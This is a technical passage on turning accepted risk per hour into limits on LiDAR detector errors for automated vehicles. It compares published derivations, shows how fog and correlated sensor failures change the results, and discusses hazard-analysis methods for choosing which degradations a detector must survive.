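To turn a limit on harm per hour into a performance target for a detector, a developer has to know how many of its errors lead to one injury. The calculation follows the Annex C.2 formula, with detector errors in place of hazardous behaviour. The probability that an error ends in harm depends on the traffic, the vehicle's speed and how hard it brakes, so it has to be estimated. Three published derivations do this in different ways. Comparing their results requires checking the time units, because a limit per tenth of a second is 36,000 times as high as the same figure per hour.

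### From collisions to missed cars

Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, start from the mean time between failures (MTBF), where a failure is a collision. A perception error causes a collision only if it coincides with a traffic situation in which it matters. A missed car does no harm if that car is pulling away, and a ghost object does no harm if nobody is following. The collision rate λ is therefore

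λ = λ_miss × p_miss + λ_ghost × p_ghost

where λ_miss is the rate of misses and p_miss is the share of driving time in which a miss would cause a collision. The other two terms are the equivalents for ghost objects. Errors in distance or speed count as misses if they make the situation look safer than it is, and as ghost objects if they make it look more dangerous. The model leaves out planning errors on the grounds that Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of formal rules for keeping a safe gap, can prevent them.

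For p_miss, the paper uses highD, a dataset of 150 hours of German motorway traffic filmed by drone. A situation counts as dangerous if the car ahead is braking, or if the following car would reach it within five seconds.

| Speed | Share of driving time | Share of that time in a dangerous situation |
|---|---|---|
| 80–100 km/h | 23.4% | 30.8% |
| 100–130 km/h | 64.0% | 17.6% |
| 130–180 km/h | 12.6% | 11.5% |

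Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives 0.199, so about one severe miss in five leads to a collision. If the vehicle may have one severe collision in 100,000 hours, the tolerable rate of severe misses is

λ_miss = 10⁻⁵ / 0.199 ≈ 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

or one in 20,000 hours. A target ten times stricter allows one in 200,000 hours.

These figures are correct, but the paper's text is less reliable than its results table. It gives the traffic factor as 0.176, which is the value for the middle speed range alone, then uses the correct 19.9% in the next sentence. Oboril and colleagues calculate from accident statistics that human drivers on German motorways have one severe collision in about 130,000 hours. Matching that rate requires no more than about 4 × 10⁻⁵ severe misses per hour, but the text rounds this limit to 10⁻⁴ in one place and 10⁻⁵ in another. A developer who used 10⁻⁴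 would accept 2.5 times as many severe misses as the limit allows.

The paper also runs the calculation in the other direction, from a real detector to a collision rate. PointPillars, tested on 1.4 hours of LiDAR recordings from the Lyft dataset, had three severe misses that lasted 17 frames in total. This is 12.1 missed frames per hour, which the paper misprints as 12.1 per second. Combined with the motorway traffic data, this rate implies a collision about every 25 minutes. The result is weak evidence about real vehicles, because this was a single academic detector that finds about 90% of objects, and the test assumed that every car ahead was stationary and that the automated car drove at the speed limit. It does show that a respectable benchmark model is far from the target, since the tolerable rate is about 240,000 times lower.

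The definition of a severe miss can lead a developer who reuses the method to exclude harmless situations twice. Oboril and colleagues define it as a miss that prevents a necessary emergency manoeuvre and can cause a severe collision. Counting misses strictly by this definition already excludes every harmless situation, so multiplying by 0.199 would exclude them again and make the limit five times too lenient. The Lyft test avoids this by counting every miss that would have been severe had the car ahead been stationary.

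Two further assumptions are reasonable in clear air but doubtful in fog. The first is that the miss rate doesn't depend on speed. Oboril and colleagues defend this by arguing that a vehicle should never drive so fast that its stopping distance exceeds its sensor range. The sensor in the earlier range table reaches only 60 m in fog with 150 m visibility. A car at 100 km/h needs 78 m to stop if it brakes at 6 m/s² after half a second, so the sensor would miss every obstacle in the farthest 18 m of the stopping distance.

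The second assumption is that errors and dangerous situations are independent. Fog makes misses more frequent and probably makes drivers ahead brake more often. If both rise together, multiplying the average miss rate by the average share of dangerous time underestimates the number of collisions. The highD data can't correct for this because they were filmed by drone, which requires a clear view of the road. Even for ordinary traffic, the paper found that the speed distribution still changed noticeably with each added recording, so 150 hours were too few.

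The calculation excludes ghost objects. According to the paper, a false alarm has to last more than a second to have noticeable consequences, and one lasting a second causes a severe collision at 130 km/h only if the driver behind is less than 20 m away. This is a fair reason to ignore brief false detections on a clear motorway, but the case is weaker in fog, where backscatter can produce false points near the sensor in scan after scan.

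### Limits that change with distance

Missing an object at 30 m is far more dangerous than missing one at 180 m, but Oboril and colleagues set a single limit for both distances. *Decomposition and Quantification of SOTIF Requirements for Perception Systems of Autonomous Vehicles* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the road ahead into eight 25 m bands and derives a separate limit for each.

Yu and colleagues quote two starting risks from earlier work: 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour from US accident data and 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ from German motorways. Both are far below Oboril's human baseline of about 8 × 10⁻⁶ severe collisions per hour, probably because they count only deaths. Yu and colleagues use the US figure, although the traffic data for their calculation come from German motorways. The German figure would make every limit about 4.5 times stricter. The paper also says in one place that the US figure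 follows from minimum endogenous mortality, which can't be right, because it is an accident rate. No calculation can settle which starting risk is right. Junietz, Steininger and Winner (2018) compared accepted risks in other fields and concluded that the acceptable level varies with the group of people affected and with the share of automated vehicles on the road.

To find out how often a miss at each distance matters, Yu and colleagues take pairs of cars from highD and let the RSS rules drive the rear car. They chose RSS after replaying 334 cut-in manoeuvres recorded on congested Chinese roads, in which it caused no collisions. They then hide the front car from the rear car for one second and count how often the two collide. The limits have to satisfy

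Σ p_i × q_i ≤ 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

where p_i is the tolerable rate of one-second misses in band i and q_i is the probability that such a miss leads to a collision.

Many combinations of limits satisfy this condition, so the paper picks the one that needs the least test driving. The driving needed to verify a limit is roughly inversely proportional to the limit, so the best p_i is inversely proportional to the square root of q_i. For example, a band in which misses are 100 times as dangerous gets a limit only ten times as strict. The published limits are 5.08 × 10⁻⁶ per hour up to 25 m, 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ from 25 to 50 m and 8.23 × 10⁻⁵ from 75 to 100 m, rising to 1.56 × 10⁻³ from 175 to 200 m. If the solver found the true optimum, misses within the first 50 m account for about 86% of the tolerated risk.

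The general formula includes ghost objects, but the experiment leaves them out because a vehicle that follows RSS is expected to respond to them with little risk of a collision. The published limits therefore apply only to missed objects, which use up the whole 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ and leave nothing for unnecessary braking or any other hazard. However, the calculation treats every collision as causing the harm in question, which makes the limits stricter than they need to be.

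In fog the limits for the distant bands become impossible to meet. A sensor that reaches 60 m misses every car at 90 m, and no retraining will bring those misses down to 8.23 × 10⁻⁵ per hour. The vehicle can still be safe if it drives slowly enough that it doesn't yet need to detect a car at 90 m, which changes q_i instead of p_i. *A Framework for Precautionary Safety for Automated Driving Systems* (2026) takes this approach, turning quantitative risk criteria into constraints on driving decisions that account for the vehicle's capabilities and the external conditions. Because q_i depends on speed, a table of tolerable misses is valid only for the speeds used to derive it.

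### Tolerating a position error of 17 metres

A detector can also find a car but misjudge its position or speed. Yu and colleagues limit these errors to 17 m and about 10 km/h. The position limit is surprisingly loose, since a 1 m error was enough to make the box fail in the earlier IoU example.

The derivation starts with an automated car at 130 km/h behind another at 80 km/h. RSS requires a gap of 109.4 m, which is just enough to avoid a collision if the front car brakes as hard as it can and the automated car takes 0.75 s to react. If the front car is closer than the detector reports, the automated car runs out of road before it has stopped. Both cars brake at 6 m/s², so an error of e metres produces a collision at the speed from which the car would have needed another e metres to stop:

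Δv = √(2 × 6 × e)

Yu and colleagues accept a Δv of up to 50 km/h, a value from earlier work. Solving for e gives 16 m, close to the 17 m they read from their simulation. The speed tolerance follows from the position tolerance, because overestimating the front car's speed shortens the gap RSS requires. At 130 km/h, an overestimate of 10 km/h shortens it by 16 m.

The 50 km/h therefore determines both tolerances, and the same equations show what happens if it changes:

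| Accepted speed difference at collision | Position tolerance | Speed tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 16 m | 10 km/h |
| 30 km/h | 5.8 m | 3.5 km/h |
| 20 km/h | 2.6 m | 1.5 km/h |
| 10 km/h | 0.6 m | 0.4 km/h |

Oboril and colleagues treat a collision as severe when the speed difference exceeds 30 km/h. By that standard, a detector that just meets the 17 m tolerance can still cause severe injuries, and the tolerance should be at most about 6 m.

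The method doesn't require errors close to the limit to be rare. Yu and colleagues drop the probability of position errors from the risk sum once they have set a maximum error. A detector that was always 16 m out would therefore pass, and the collisions it caused would not count towards the 6.8 × 10⁻⁷. Each tolerance also uses up the whole safety margin by itself. If the detector places a car 17 m too far away and reports its speed as 80 km/h instead of 70 km/h, the collision happens at about 64 km/h.

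The choice of 130 and 80 km/h is sound because the paper's equations show that other speed combinations tolerate the same error or a larger one. The paper mistakenly justifies the choice by saying that other combinations tolerate smaller errors, which would be a reason to use one of those instead.

### Splitting the error rate by condition

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021; later version 2022) includes a term for the weather, which both of these derivations lack. Its Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP) is a template for the part of a safety argument that connects the vehicle's risk to the detector's test results. Every claim in the template is an upper bound on a probability, and the bounds combine by arithmetic, so a developer can trace each test result up to the top claim.

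The central concept is the hazardous misperception pattern, which pairs a driving scenario with the sequences of errors that would cause a crash in it. For example, the scenario might be a stationary car ahead, and the pattern a run of misses long enough to interrupt braking for half a second. The template gives each pattern a share of the risk budget and reserves another share for crashes that no pattern covers. The risk from one pattern is the product of three factors:

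- how often the scenario occurs
- the probability that the harmful sequence of errors occurs in it
- the probability that the sequence ends in a crash.

The second factor depends on the detector, and it can be thousands of times higher in some conditions than in others. Salay and colleagues split it using the law of total probability:

P(M|H) = Σ P(M|H, C_j) × P(C_j|H)

Here H is the scenario, M is the harmful sequence of errors, and the conditions C_j don't overlap and together cover every case. Each term is the frequency of a condition multiplied by the error rate under that condition, which is how the vehicle's risk calculation accounts for rain, fog or a dirty sensor window.

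The case study applies the template to PointPillars in a small German city, with a speed limit of 40 km/h and ten frames per second. The vehicle approaches a stationary car for up to 55 frames. Salay and colleagues used physics and simulation to work out that the worst interruption in braking becomes dangerous after 0.48 s, or five frames. The tracking software keeps a car in its output until the detector has missed it in nine consecutive frames, so a dangerous interruption takes at least 14 misses. The only special condition was crowding, defined as more than ten objects within 40 m.

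| | Uncrowded | Crowded |
|---|---|---|
| Share of scenes (upper bound) | 97.3% | 4.3% |
| Frames tested | 1,479 | 67 |
| Frames in which PointPillars missed the car | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on that rate (99% interval) | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames | 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.06 × 10⁻³ |
| Contribution to the total | 1.12 × 10⁻⁵ | 8.86 × 10⁻⁵ |

The two contributions add up to 9.98 × 10⁻⁵ per approach. Salay and colleagues assume one approach every 500 m and count every harmful sequence as a crash, which gives a final bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷. This is a probability per frame, so it can't be compared directly with the 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ that Yu and colleagues allow. At 36,000 frames an hour, it amounts to 8 × 10⁻³ crashes per hour, or one in about 126 hours.

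Crowded scenes contribute 89% of the total, even though the detector missed fewer cars in them. They dominate because there were only 67 crowded frames, which leaves a wide margin of error. Calculating the probability of 14 misses in a series of chances also magnifies any change in the miss rate. Salay and colleagues used an approximation that works poorly for three misses in 67 frames. An exact binomial calculation raises the upper bound from 11% to about 15%, and the probability of 14 misses rises from 0.2% to nearly 4%. The final figure would then be about one crash every eight hours. A larger number of crowded test frames would lower the bound considerably without any change to the detector.

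Dividing the risk into more conditions has a similar drawback. If four bounds each hold with 99% confidence, they all hold together with at least 96% confidence, but for 50 bounds that minimum falls to 50%. Betschinske and colleagues criticise the standard's calculation for leaving out such uncertainty, and Salay and colleagues acknowledge that ISCaP doesn't yet handle it systematically.

### Adding fog to the sum

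The case study covers only clear summer days, but its numbers can be used to estimate the effect of fog. Suppose that one approach in 200 takes place in dense fog, and that PointPillars then misses the stationary car in 30% of frames. The probability of at least 14 misses in 55 frames is about 80%, so fog contributes 0.005 × 0.8 = 4 × 10⁻³ to the total. That is 40 times the contribution of all clear-weather driving, and it raises the bound to about one crash every three hours.

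A developer can also reverse the calculation to get a performance target. To keep the contribution of fog to 10⁻⁵, a tenth of the clear-weather total, the probability of a harmful sequence in fog must be no more than 10⁻⁵ / 0.005 = 2 × 10⁻³. According to the table, this corresponds to missing the car in 11% of foggy frames. The target holds only if fog is as rare as assumed and misses are independent from frame to frame. If fog were ten times as common, the target would be stricter.

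The frequency in this sum is the share of encounters with a stationary car that happen in fog, which differs from the share of hours with fog at the nearest weather station. Salay and colleagues suggest weather bureaus as a source, but warn that a condition and a scenario can be linked, as when rain makes the road slippery as well as hard to see. Stationary cars are probably more common in fog because fog causes collisions, which would raise the frequency. An ODD that excludes dense fog lowers it, but only to the extent that the vehicle recognises the fog and acts on it.

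The formula is exact only if the conditions cover every case. ISCaP puts everything unlisted into a nominal condition, including degradations that nobody has listed. If the test frames for that condition all show clear weather, the measured miss rate will be too low for a vehicle that sometimes drives with mud on its sensor window. Salay and colleagues propose separating out the unlisted abnormal cases in future work. The list of scenarios can be incomplete too. They suggest basing the reserve for uncovered crashes on a US catalogue of pre-crash situations that accounts for 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, but the catalogue describes crashes involving human drivers, and a vehicle whose detector mistakes steam for a lorry may well crash in ways that they don't.

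### Misses that last

Suppose two detectors each miss a stationary car in 5% of frames. The first misses at random. By the binomial calculation in the case study, it misses 14 or more of 55 frames in about four approaches out of ten million. The second never detects 1% of cars, perhaps because they are matt black, and misses the rest at random in about 4% of frames. It misses 14 or more frames in one approach out of 100, roughly 26,000 times as often as the first.

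Oboril and colleagues recognise that their model doesn't distinguish between such detectors, because it treats every frame as a new situation. They compare one miss lasting 500 frames with 100 misses lasting five frames each, in a recording of 1,000 frames. Both cases give an error rate of 0.5, though a vehicle might hardly react to the short misses. In their Lyft test, counting three events instead of 17 frames would have increased the time between collisions from 25 minutes to more than two hours. The model by Czarnecki and Kuwajima avoids this problem because it classifies whole sequences of errors.

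Whether degradation produces scattered or lasting misses depends on its cause. Salay and colleagues suggest treating errors caused by precipitation as independent within that condition, unlike errors caused by a car's reflective surface, which recur in every frame. This is plausible for snow, since each scan meets different snowflakes. But a fog bank weakens the echo from the same car in every scan until the LiDAR gets closer, and mud blocks the same direction until somebody cleans the sensor window. The 11% target above is much too lenient for these conditions.

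Fog also removes the tracker's protection. In the case study, the tracker maintains a car's track through nine missed frames because the detector has already found the car. A stationary car that emerges from fog has no track yet, so the first misses directly delay braking. At 40 km/h the approach begins 35 m from the car, but in fog with 50 m visibility the sensor in the earlier example reaches only 31 m. The vehicle would lose three or four frames before the car came into range.

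A limit on the miss rate per frame is therefore a poor performance target for degraded conditions. A better target would limit the share of encounters in which the detector misses an obstacle for longer than is safe, such as half a second within the vehicle's stopping distance. Yu and colleagues come close to this by deriving their limits for misses that last one second. Those limits apply only if the developer counts misses in the same way.

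### Sensors that fail in the same weather

Most automated vehicles carry cameras and radar as well as LiDAR, so if one sensor misses a car, another may detect it. The probability that two sensors both miss the car equals the very low product of their miss rates only if the sensors fail independently, and weather can affect both at once.

Suppose a camera and a LiDAR each miss a car in 0.1% of encounters in clear air and in 30% in fog, with fog present 1% of the time. Each sensor's average miss rate is then about 0.4%, and multiplying the averages suggests that both miss the same car in 0.0016% of encounters. The correct calculation multiplies within each condition first:

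0.99 × 0.001² + 0.01 × 0.3² ≈ 0.0009

or 0.09%, more than 50 times as high. Almost all of these joint misses happen in fog.

Even this assumes that the sensors miss independently of each other in fog. If light and dense fog are equally common, and each sensor misses in 10% of encounters in light fog and 50% in dense fog, each still misses in 30% on average. But both miss together in 13% of encounters, rather than the 9% expected under independence, because dense fog impairs both. Finer weather categories reduce the error but need more data. Radar helps more than a second optical sensor would, since its longer waves pass through fog with little loss. Yu and colleagues report that Qiu and colleagues earlier modelled such correlations with a Markov process, compared four ways of combining sensors, and also found correlation important for reliability.

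Yu and colleagues' method for dividing a limit between sensors cannot represent joint failures. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. They disturbed the camera and LiDAR detections fed to a tracking program, recorded how its errors changed, and fitted a linear model. In this model, each sensor's errors add a fixed amount to the total, regardless of what the other sensor does. A car missed by both sensors therefore counts no more than two cars missed by one sensor each, although the vehicle can still detect those two with its other sensor. They leave common causes of camera and LiDAR failure to future work.

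Under the derived requirements, the LiDAR detector may miss 3.49% of objects and have a false-positive rate of 68.34%. The permitted false-positive rate is oddly high because the limit being divided applied only to misses. To check the result, Yu and colleagues simulated detectors that met the requirements and found a miss rate of 1.38 × 10⁻⁴, which they say satisfies the limit. However, the limit is 5.87 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, while the simulated rate is per frame. At ten frames per second, the simulated rate means about five missed frames an hour, nearly a million times the limit. The check therefore doesn't show that the sensor requirements achieve the intended safety.

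### Injecting errors into a simulation

All three derivations need the probability that a given error leads to a crash. Salay and colleagues set it to 1 in their case study, which is safe but makes the limits stricter than necessary. They suggest estimating it by simulating many random drives, inserting the harmful sequence of errors into each, and counting the crashes.

*Safety of the Intended Functionality Validation for Automated Driving Systems* (Expósito Jiménez, Macher et al., 2024) inserts the errors one step earlier, in the point cloud. It simulates reduced visibility by deleting all points beyond a chosen distance, and reduced accuracy by adding noise. The software then has to detect the obstacle, plan and brake in a test with a top speed of 80 km/h. The vehicle never behaved hazardously when visibility was limited to 45 m or more. The probability of hazardous behaviour was 0.66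 at 30 m, and 1 at 20 m and 15 m. With the paper's settings, the RSS formula requires 81 m for a stationary obstacle at 80 km/h, so a limit derived from RSS alone would have been much stricter than the simulated vehicle needed.

Expósito Jiménez and colleagues then multiply the probability of hazardous behaviour at each visibility level by its exposure and a factor for the severity of harm. The risk is 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ for 30 m, 7.0 × 10⁻⁴ for 20 m and 2.6 × 10⁻⁴ for 15 m. It is highest at 20 m because the worst visibility is rarer and hardly more harmful. However, the exposures are exact powers of 1/e (0.368, 0.135, 0.050 and so on), so they look like assumptions rather than measurements. They are also cumulative. The exposure for 20 m includes the time at 15 m, so adding up the risks across levels would count that time twice.

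Real weather data would need finer categories than the usual ones. The paper lists five visibility classes, the lowest running from 0 to 61 m. Every LiDAR range limit from 60 m, where the vehicle was safe, down to 15 m, where it always got into trouble, falls within that class. Knowing how often visibility drops below 61 m would therefore not be enough to calculate the risk. Visibility also differs from LiDAR range, so the distances don't correspond directly.

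When a developer tests a triggering condition such as snowfall, Expósito Jiménez and colleagues require the simulation to degrade all the sensors at the same time and with equal fidelity. A simulation that applies fog to the LiDAR but not the camera would overestimate how well the vehicle copes. The cropping has a similar bias, because it leaves every point within the limit unchanged, while real fog also weakens near echoes and adds false points. Error injection can show what a vehicle does when it fails to detect a car for half a second, but measuring how often that happens in fog requires testing the detector on fog-degraded point clouds or realistic imitations of them.

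## Using hazard analysis to decide which corruptions must be survived

Before testing a detector on degraded point clouds, a developer has to choose the degradations and their strength. Robustness benchmarks apply the same list of corruptions to a delivery robot at walking pace and a car on a motorway, whereas hazard analysis produces a list specific to the vehicle. Experts start with a hazardous behaviour, work out which perception errors could cause it, and trace each error back to conditions that the vehicle can meet on the road.

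Each entry in the finished list needs a corruption, a strength, an operating situation and a permitted error. "The detector must cope with fog" gives only the corruption, so no test could show whether a detector meets it. A complete entry might allow the detector to miss a stationary car in the vehicle's lane for longer than half a second in at most one approach in 1,000, in fog with visibility down to 180 m and at speeds up to 80 km/h.

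A detector cannot survive every degradation. A patch of mud that blocks half a degree of the sensor's view can hide a pedestrian 0.5 m wide at 58 m, and no network can find a pedestrian who returns no points. Another part of the vehicle must then meet the requirement by recognising the blocked sector and either cleaning the window or slowing the vehicle.

### Guide words for the sensor and its output

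The chemical industry developed the hazard and operability study (HAZOP) to analyse flows through pipework. Analysts divide the system into parts, list each part's parameters, such as flow and pressure, and pair each parameter with each of a fixed set of guide words, such as "no", "more", "less" and "other than". They then ask what each pair would mean, what could cause it and what would follow. For example, "less flow" could mean a leak. Some pairs mean nothing, but working through all of them makes the analysts consider cases they would otherwise skip.

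Zendel and colleagues applied the method to a generic LiDAR. They adapted an existing model of a camera system by separating the laser emitter from other light sources and by adding the steps that join measurements into a point cloud. Five experts interpreted the combinations and agreed on 136 entries, each linked to an entry in an older list for stereo cameras. These are some of their examples, slightly reworded:

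| Part | Parameter | Guide word | Stereo camera | LiDAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light sources | Intensity | More | Overexposure of a directly lit object | Saturated sensor, lost signal |
| Emitter | Beam | Less | Good lighting in only a small part of the scene | Beams too far apart to catch important details |
| Object | Reflectance | No | Dark object without texture or shading | Dark object without an echo |
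| Object | Transparency | More | Invisible object | Measurement of the scenery behind the object |
| Receiver optics | Viewing position | Part of | Near objects out of focus | No detection below the minimum working distance |

Zendel and colleagues call each entry a "hazard", but the entries describe losses of data quality, not vehicle behaviour or injuries. They are closer to what ISO 21448 calls triggering conditions and performance insufficiencies. Each entry supplies only the corruption, and the rest of the requirement still has to be specified. For example, "No reflectance" doesn't specify how dark the object is, how far away it is or how fast the car is travelling.

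The paper's main conclusion is that adding a LiDAR to a camera won't solve all robustness problems, because the two sensors share many causes of degradation. The examples support this, but the method also favours it, because the experts used the camera entries as inspiration and linked every LiDAR entry to one of them. This made them more likely to think of shared causes than of causes that affect only LiDAR.

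Molloy and McDermid (2022), in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems’ Perception Capabilities*, apply guide words to the perception software's output. They start with a driving function, such as adaptive cruise control, and a parameter it relies on, such as the distance to the car ahead. They then look for any large difference between the vehicle's internal picture and the real world that could lead to an unsafe decision. For each difference, they record the road type, the consequences, the possible causes and a derived safety requirement.

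The adapted guide words omit the classical "before" and "after" and add "intermittent", for objects that appear and disappear from one image to the next. The fatal Uber crash in Tempe, Arizona, is an example of "intermittent", because the system repeatedly changed its classification of the pedestrian and discarded the record of her movement each time. It also identified her as a pedestrian only 1.2 s before impact, which falls under "late".

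Combining the two analyses links vehicle behaviour to sensor physics, although Molloy and McDermid's own examples cover only cameras and radar. For example, a vehicle may need to make an emergency stop for a stationary car in fog. Weak echoes can cause the detector to miss the car ("no"), report it only when it is too close for the vehicle to stop ("late") or report it in some scans but not others ("intermittent"). Backscatter can cause it to report a car that doesn't exist ("as well as"). These errors need different measurements, such as the distance at first detection, the longest run of misses and the number of ghost objects per hour.

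### Checking the entries in recordings and in the laboratory

A list of conceivable degradations doesn't show which ones matter on the road. Zendel and colleagues, who found many point clouds degraded by spray in the A2D2 recordings, also checked for dark objects and overexposure. Airborne particles accounted for 181 of the 199 strongly degraded cases, dark objects for 14 and overexposure for four, although overexposure accounted for 2,691 of the 3,455 frames that the classifiers flagged. Many of the overexposed images showed bright sky, where a LiDAR has nothing to measure.

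This is a good reason to give spray a high priority, but it isn't an estimate of how often LiDAR degrades. The classifiers examined only camera images, so they would not have flagged a frame with a clear image and a damaged point cloud. A2D2 contains only well-lit daylight scenes, and its publishers had already filtered the point clouds. The researchers also rated unclear cases as slight, including many of the dark moving cars.

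Zendel and colleagues then placed objects about 2.5 m from an inexpensive automotive LiDAR in a dark room and compared the results with a plain reference surface. The sensor recorded 23% of the expected points for a glass jug, but nearly all of them lay off the jug's surface, many on the wall behind. It recorded 5% for an empty acrylic stand and the full number when the stand held a sheet of paper. Infrared lamps had no noticeable effect when they lit an object, even though they could deliver more than four times the laser's power at its wavelength, but when aimed directly at the sensor, they left gaps in the point cloud around them.

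The thresholds for "hazardous" performance in these experiments come from the sensor's specifications or from trial and error, and they have little to do with driving. A surface in very black paint failed partly because its points lay 2.2 cm from their true position, an error that would make no difference to a braking car. The same surface returned all the expected points, although according to the HAZOP entry a very dark object becomes invisible. The entry is still worth keeping, because at 150 m the echo would be 3,600 times weaker than at 2.5 m and the sensor might well miss it.

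The sensor's manual gives a minimum working distance of 1 m, but in the experiments flat surfaces showed significant artefacts at distances up to 2.2 m. This is a strong reason to include near objects in the list for a car that parks itself or moves off in a crowd.

### How many misses the vehicle can absorb

Czarnecki and Kuwajima determine the permitted error by working backwards from the vehicle's behaviour to the detector. At each component, they look for the weakest precondition, the complete set of input errors that would produce a given bad output. In their main example, a car travelling at 15 m/s approaches a stationary car 117.5 m ahead and should brake gently, at 1 m/s². The hazardous behaviour is an interruption in braking.

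The equations of motion show that interruptions to braking totalling less than 1.97 s can't cause a collision, because the car can compensate by braking harder, at up to 8 m/s². Longer interruptions permit more severe harm, and a collision in the highest severity class, S3, requires more than 3.57 s. In this example, each frame in which the planner receives no car interrupts braking for a tenth of a second, so the planner can tolerate up to 18 such frames out of 150. The tracker bridges short runs of misses, so the detector can sometimes miss the car in more than 18 frames. Describing exactly when is difficult, so Czarnecki and Kuwajima apply the same limit to the detector, which is simpler and conservative.

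Czarnecki and Kuwajima then adjusted the model to match real driving software with a LiDAR detector and tested it in a detailed simulator. The model predicted that 16 consecutive misses would be safe if the tracker had already found the car. In the simulator, 23 misses caused no collisions in 100 runs, 24 caused a collision in 17% of runs, and 27 caused one in every run. The model was stricter mainly because it assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as possible whenever it stopped braking. They conclude that a developer can control the risk by limiting the probability of 24 or more misses in 56 frames.

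A cautious developer might choose a lower number, because 100 simulations without a collision are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a collision probability of up to 3%. The choice greatly affects the result. If a detector misses the car in 30% of foggy frames, and each miss is independent, it will miss at least 24 of 56 frames in about 3% of approaches, but at least 17 in about 53%. These percentages are only a rough guide, since misses in fog tend to come in runs.

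Czarnecki and Kuwajima also sort conditions by whether they affect the sensor data, the outcome of the hazardous behaviour, or both. Rain affects both, since it degrades the point cloud and lengthens the stopping distance. A corrupted point cloud reproduces only rain's effect on the data, so the requirement must also state the road friction as part of the operating situation. The method doesn't work well for driving systems that consist mainly of neural networks, because the signals between their parts have no clear meaning and the developer can't count missed cars in them.

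### An illustrative example: how dense a fog?

Suppose a car drives at 80 km/h, reacts in 0.75 s and brakes at 6 m/s². It travels 17 m before it starts to brake and another 41 m before it stops, or about 58 m altogether. Its LiDAR can detect a dark target at up to 150 m in clear air. By the range relation, the echo from a distance R in fog is equally strong when

exp(−2aR) / R² = 1 / 150²

which gives a = ln(150/R) / R for the extinction coefficient. At 58 m, a is about 0.0165 per metre, and the visibility 3/a is about 180 m. At this speed the detector must therefore survive fog with visibility down to about 180 m. In denser fog the vehicle has to slow down or leave its ODD, which could mean stopping somewhere safe. The table repeats the calculation for other speeds.

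| Speed | Stopping distance | Minimum visibility |
|---|---|---|
| 100 km/h | 85 m | 450 m |
| 80 km/h | 58 m | 180 m |
| 60 km/h | 36 m | 74 m |
| 50 km/h | 26 m | 46 m |
| 30 km/h | 12 m | 14 m |

Slowing from 80 to 60 km/h lets the vehicle drive in fog more than twice as dense. But if the road is wet and the vehicle can brake at only 4 m/s², it needs 78 m to stop from 80 km/h, and the minimum visibility doubles to about 360 m. Listing fog and wet roads only as separate conditions would leave out this combined effect.

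The vehicle also has to estimate how dense the fog is. Molloy and McDermid point out that changes in the noise from backscattered light can reveal rain or fog, and suggest switching to a speed-limited mode when the weather impairs the sensors. If the vehicle's estimate of visibility can be 30% too high, it must slow down as soon as the estimate drops below about 235 m.

A learned detector may need considerably more margin, because the calculation only gives the distance at which one echo is just strong enough to register. A detector needs several points on the car ahead, often in several scans. If confirming an object takes five scans at ten per second, and the reaction time doesn't already include them, the vehicle carrying the LiDAR travels another 11 m. The minimum visibility then rises from 180 m to about 265 m.

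Backscatter makes the problem worse. At 58 m in this fog, the echo keeps only 15% of its clear-air strength, which matches the worst group in the Fog-FWL experiments. In that group, the true surface was the strongest peak for just 11.6% of the beams. A scanner with beams 0.2° apart sends about 65 of them to the rear of a car at 58 m. If the sensor reports only the strongest peak and the same percentage applies, about eight points remain. This estimate is rough because the experiments used a different sensor at shorter distances, but clear-weather training data may contain no cars at that distance with so few points.

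The choice of clear-air range matters even more. If 150 m is the distance at which the sensor receives a single echo from a dark target, and the detector can recognise a dark car only up to 75 m, the minimum visibility at 80 km/h becomes about 670 m. The developer should therefore start from the detector's measured range for the whole object, not the sensor's data sheet. The developer then has to test in real fog whether the detector reaches the calculated distance.

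### Human tolerance as a reference

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) proposes that if a person can still recognise what is in an image after it has been changed, a vision model should recognise it too. One advantage of this standard is that developers can apply it without information about speed or braking. Another is that a model that fails where people succeed has a weakness that better training might remove.

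Human perception doesn't transfer easily to LiDAR as a reference, because people don't drive by looking at point clouds. An experimenter could show participants the points on a screen, but the results would depend on the colours, the dot size and whether they could rotate the view. Given a minute to rotate the cloud, a participant may find a car that a driver would have to recognise in a fraction of a second.

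A driver's view through the windscreen is no better as a reference. Light from another car reaches the driver after crossing the fog once, but the laser pulse has to cross it twice. With 180 m visibility, a driver can still make out a large dark car 120 m away in daylight, whereas the LiDAR in the example can't detect it beyond 58 m. The LiDAR could not meet a requirement based on human vision in these conditions. At night, such a requirement could be too lenient, since the LiDAR has its own light source and the driver may see nothing outside the headlights.

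Human tolerance of a corruption also doesn't directly determine whether the risk is acceptable. Fog that hides a pedestrian from both people and detectors is still dangerous if the vehicle keeps driving at the same speed. Comparing people with the network is more useful for diagnosis. If people can find a car in the degraded point cloud and the network can't, the developer can try to improve the network. If people can't find it either, the developer will probably have to change the sensor, the speed or the ODD.

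### Conditions that experts miss

The main objection to hazard analysis is that experts can list only the conditions they think of. They also make mistakes about those. Molloy and McDermid reverse the effects of distance errors in their table for automatic emergency braking. They list braking too early as the result of overestimating the distance to the car ahead, and braking too late as the result of underestimating it. Their table for adaptive cruise control correctly shows that an overestimate brings the vehicle too close. A developer who relied on the braking table would treat overestimation, the dangerous error, as a nuisance.

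Coverage measures are meant to expose gaps by laying out possible conditions in a grid. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues, 2025), a position paper about cameras, starts from a published list of noise factors, which are influences that degrade the sensor's output. It sorts them into five groups: differences between individual units, changes over time, usage, environment and interactions with other systems. Each factor has a few possible states. A lens scratch, for example, can be insignificant, tolerable or bad enough to impair detection.

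Every feasible combination of states within a group becomes one row of a grid, and each row sets the conditions under which a performance requirement must hold. In one example, the detector must correctly locate pedestrians on or near a crossing 50 m ahead under all the conditions in a given row. This is close to the complete entry described above, since the grid specifies the corruption and its strength. However, it lacks a permitted error rate, and the experts decide the limit of "tolerable".

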